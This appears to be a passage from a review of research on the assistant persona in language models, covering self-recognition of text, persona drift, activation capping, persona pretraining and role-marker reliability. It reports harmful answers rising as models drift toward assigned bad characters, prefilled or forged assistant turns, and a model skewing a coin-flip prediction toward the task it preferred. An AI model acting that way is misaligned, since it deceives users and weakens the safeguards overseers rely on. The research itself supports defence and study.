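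The assistant claimed 89% of the librarian's summaries and 5% of the pirate's as its own. The farther a character's internal state was from the assistant's, the fewer of that character's summaries the assistant claimed, with a correlation of −0.88 across the 22 characters. G. also compared the model's average entropy on a character's summaries when it read them as the assistant and as that character. The more the assistant's entropy exceeded the character's, the fewer summaries the assistant claimed, with a correlation of −0.81.

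For other pairs of characters, comparing the reader's entropy with the writer's predicted the answers when the reader was similar to the assistant, such as the professor, but not when the reader was the pirate, the dragon or Shakespeare. For those readers, comparing the reader with the assistant predicted the answers better, even though the assistant had not written the text. G. suggests that the model runs a rough version of Bayes' rule with only two candidates, the character it is playing and the assistant.

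G. tried each of the other 22 characters in place of the assistant to check whether any could replace it in this comparison. The assistant ranked among the best three references for seven of the eight most distinctive readers. This supports a special role for the assistant, although another character sometimes did better. For readers who resembled the assistant, it ranked between 15th and 22nd out of 23. The study covers one model and reports correlations without identifying the mechanism. Part of G.'s explanation also depends on describing each character by its difference from the assistant. The researchers chose this description, and the network may not represent characters that way.

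A smaller experiment in the same paper shows the prior more directly. The model answered a question as a detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. G. then measured how surprising each answer was to the model when its instructions described only a helpful assistant. Over the first 20 tokens, the answers were two to three times as surprising as under the original instructions, and the gap narrowed over the next several dozen tokens. An ideal model would show the same pattern if it started with most of its prior on the assistant and gradually recognized another speaker.

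### Drift in long conversations

The assistant marker stays the same throughout a conversation, but the character behind it can change. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. In all three models they tested, the assistant stayed close to its usual place on the axis in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away when simulated users talked through emotional problems or pressed it about its own nature.

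The assistant's position on the axis depended mostly on the latest message, whose content explained 53–77% of the variation. That content explained only about 10% of the variation in how far the assistant had moved since its previous reply. The assistant can still drift gradually over a conversation, because each message depends on the ones before it.

Across many characters, models were more likely to answer harmful questions the further they had moved from the assistant, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But distance does not always cause harm. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant on the axis, and the demon gives more harmful answers.

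Lu and colleagues also tested a remedy called activation capping. If $h$ is the internal state at one layer, $v$ the direction of the axis and $\tau$ the lowest position allowed, they replace $h$ with

$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

The term $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the state's current position on the axis. If it is below $\tau$, the formula moves the state back to $\tau$; otherwise nothing changes. Capping at several layers cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a bad character, with no loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

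### Installing the character in pretraining

If post-training mostly works with characters the model has already learned, a developer could add the intended character earlier, during pretraining. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, did this with a speaker label inside ordinary pretraining text. They chose about 10% of the documents, both harmful and harmless, and had another model write a short comment on each from the intended assistant's point of view. Each comment follows a special assistant marker and applies a written set of values to the document so far. The model being pretrained trains on the comments along with the documents.

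The comments average 53 tokens and add about 0.55% to the training text. Minder and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, then gave them all the same post-training. The same comments appeared throughout pretraining in one version and only in the last stage in another. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, the model with early comments chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the model with late comments. The difference was only about 4 points for a smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. For resistance to harmful requests, late comments worked at least as well as early ones.

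Minder and colleagues tested whether the character had carried over from pretraining by removing every post-training example that cited certain articles of the written values. The model with early comments still cited those articles, at 21% of its usual rate on average, while an ordinary model never cited them.

The improvement on the dilemmas appeared only when the post-training replies expressed the same character as the comments. Using the same marker in both stages had a small effect, so the network apparently connected the comments to the replies mainly by what the character said.

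Minder and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they conclude that post-training can't install values that were not learned in pretraining. Their post-training consisted of 300,000 single-turn conversations with model answers, and they leave open what a long run of reinforcement learning would do. Their method also labels only one speaker, so everyone else in the corpus remains as anonymous as before.

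### What happens to other voices

Demski complains that Claude's own style tends to get into the fiction users ask it to write. In Demski's view, the base model is very good at continuing text in any voice, but later training damages that ability because developers take no care to preserve it.

*Many Are My Names* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find features inside the network that bring out the assistant's traits and identity. These features are still present when the assistant plays a character, but not in stories where the assistant doesn't speak. The study finds no group of features that controls only the assistant's style, so a developer may not be able to remove that style without changing other behaviour.

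Post-training also makes answers less varied. G. and Lindsey gave models open-ended prompts and found that the topic of a reply was largely fixed before its first word in post-trained models, but not in base models. A user who asks for ten stories may therefore get the same idea several times.

But the loss is mostly confined to the assistant's turns. Entropy was higher on users' turns and on web text. Marks and colleagues report that when Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without any role markers, it continued with the end of a programming file, much as a base model might. The network can still write as other authors, but an ordinary chat user can't easily get it to do so, because the program puts every request in chat format.

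Assistants imitate authors on request with mixed success. In the French test that Wang reports, a classifier matched about two thirds of the models' imitations to the right author, well below its accuracy on real texts. Imitations often have enough of an author's habits to be recognizable, but a classifier might match a caricature to the right author as easily as a faithful copy.

Distinctive styles are probably easier to imitate. Llama's pirate summaries were so unlike its usual writing that, in the assistant role, it classified 95% of them as not its own. By contrast, Demski's brother writes plain emails, and the generated versions sounded like Spock. G. also found that Llama can recognize famous authors from a few snippets, though that doesn't guarantee it can write in their styles.

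Attempts to keep the assistant stable may make models worse at imitation. Lu and colleagues found that requests for a particular authorial voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant. Capping, one such attempt, would pull the models back, but none of the tests of its side effects involved fiction or imitation.

### How reliable the markers are

Role markers are useful, but they appear in the same token sequence as the text they label. Developers can make a marker hard to forge by reserving special tokens that users can't type. The network must still learn what the marker means, and the rest of the context can weaken the marker's effect on the output. A separate channel for control signals, like the encoder that Castillo and colleagues built, avoids some of this interference.

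A model sometimes fails to treat the markers as speaker labels. *The persona selection model* describes a case in which a user sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, and the model replied with a long piece of Python code. The role markers around the message also appear in programs that call Anthropic's models, so the model probably processed the whole conversation as part of such a program.

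More often, the model reads the marker correctly, but the text attributed to the assistant is out of character. A long series of such examples is evidence that this assistant behaves that way. Marks and colleagues similarly explain that a model tends to continue an answer someone else has begun for it because the marker attributes the opening words to the assistant.

Models use more than the marker to identify whose words they are reading. G. and Lindsey found that Llama was more certain on its own text than on other models' text, even when they placed both in the user's turn or removed the markers. In Olmo 3, this effect appeared after training on example answers, but only in the assistant's turn. It spread to text outside that turn after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Recognizing its own writing could help a model detect words that someone else has put in its turn, although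 the difference in certainty was close to zero in the smallest models tested.

The assistant's character can also affect the model's predictions in turns labelled as someone else's. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that promised it a harmless task if a coin came up heads and a harmful one if it came up tails. The message stopped just before the result, so the model had to predict the next word in a turn labelled as the user's. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variations, the post-trained model consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually stayed near 50%.
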